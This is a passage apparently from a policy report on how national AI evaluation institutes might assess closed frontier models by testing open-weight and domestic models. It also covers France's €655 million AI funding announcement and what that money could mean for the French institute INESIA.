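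An institute can also learn about closed models by testing open-weight ones. The German Marshall Fund cites reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does. If that is right, an institute could measure much of the danger from models like Fable 5 without an Anthropic account, and warn its country's power companies. RUSI agrees that open models have come close on some tests of hacking skill, but thinks closed models are still better at the hardest reasoning about how to exploit a weakness. Testing an open model also can't show whether Anthropic's safeguards work, because those are part of Anthropic's product.

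Domestic models offer a different kind of secure access, because the institute and the developer answer to the same government. South Korea has Kakao, Canada has Cohere and France has Mistral. In the Lords debate, a peer who advises the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, said the institute could lead the training of a British model "for millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". Testing such models would keep an institute's staff in practice, and a government could require access by law without asking Washington. But most claims about dangerous abilities concern American models.

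France's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, made the broadest argument for autonomy on 16 June, four days after the order. He said France should not depend on the goodwill of partners who can turn off the tap, and announced €655 million of new public investment in AI. According to Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* (2026), the money will support infrastructure, computing power, research and companies. The government will also give a million civil servants an assistant based on Mistral's models.

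Lecornu is right about the dependence, and his plan would protect French ministries from suddenly losing an assistant. It does less for the French institute, INESIA. A civil servant can switch from an American chatbot to a French one, but an evaluator checking Anthropic's claims about Mythos can't test Mistral's model instead. The German Marshall Fund also doubts that Europe can achieve full technological independence. The computing power may be the most useful part of the plan for INESIA. If INESIA received even 1% of the €655 million, it would have about as much as Canada's institute gets in a year, and could use it to run the largest open-weight models on French computers.
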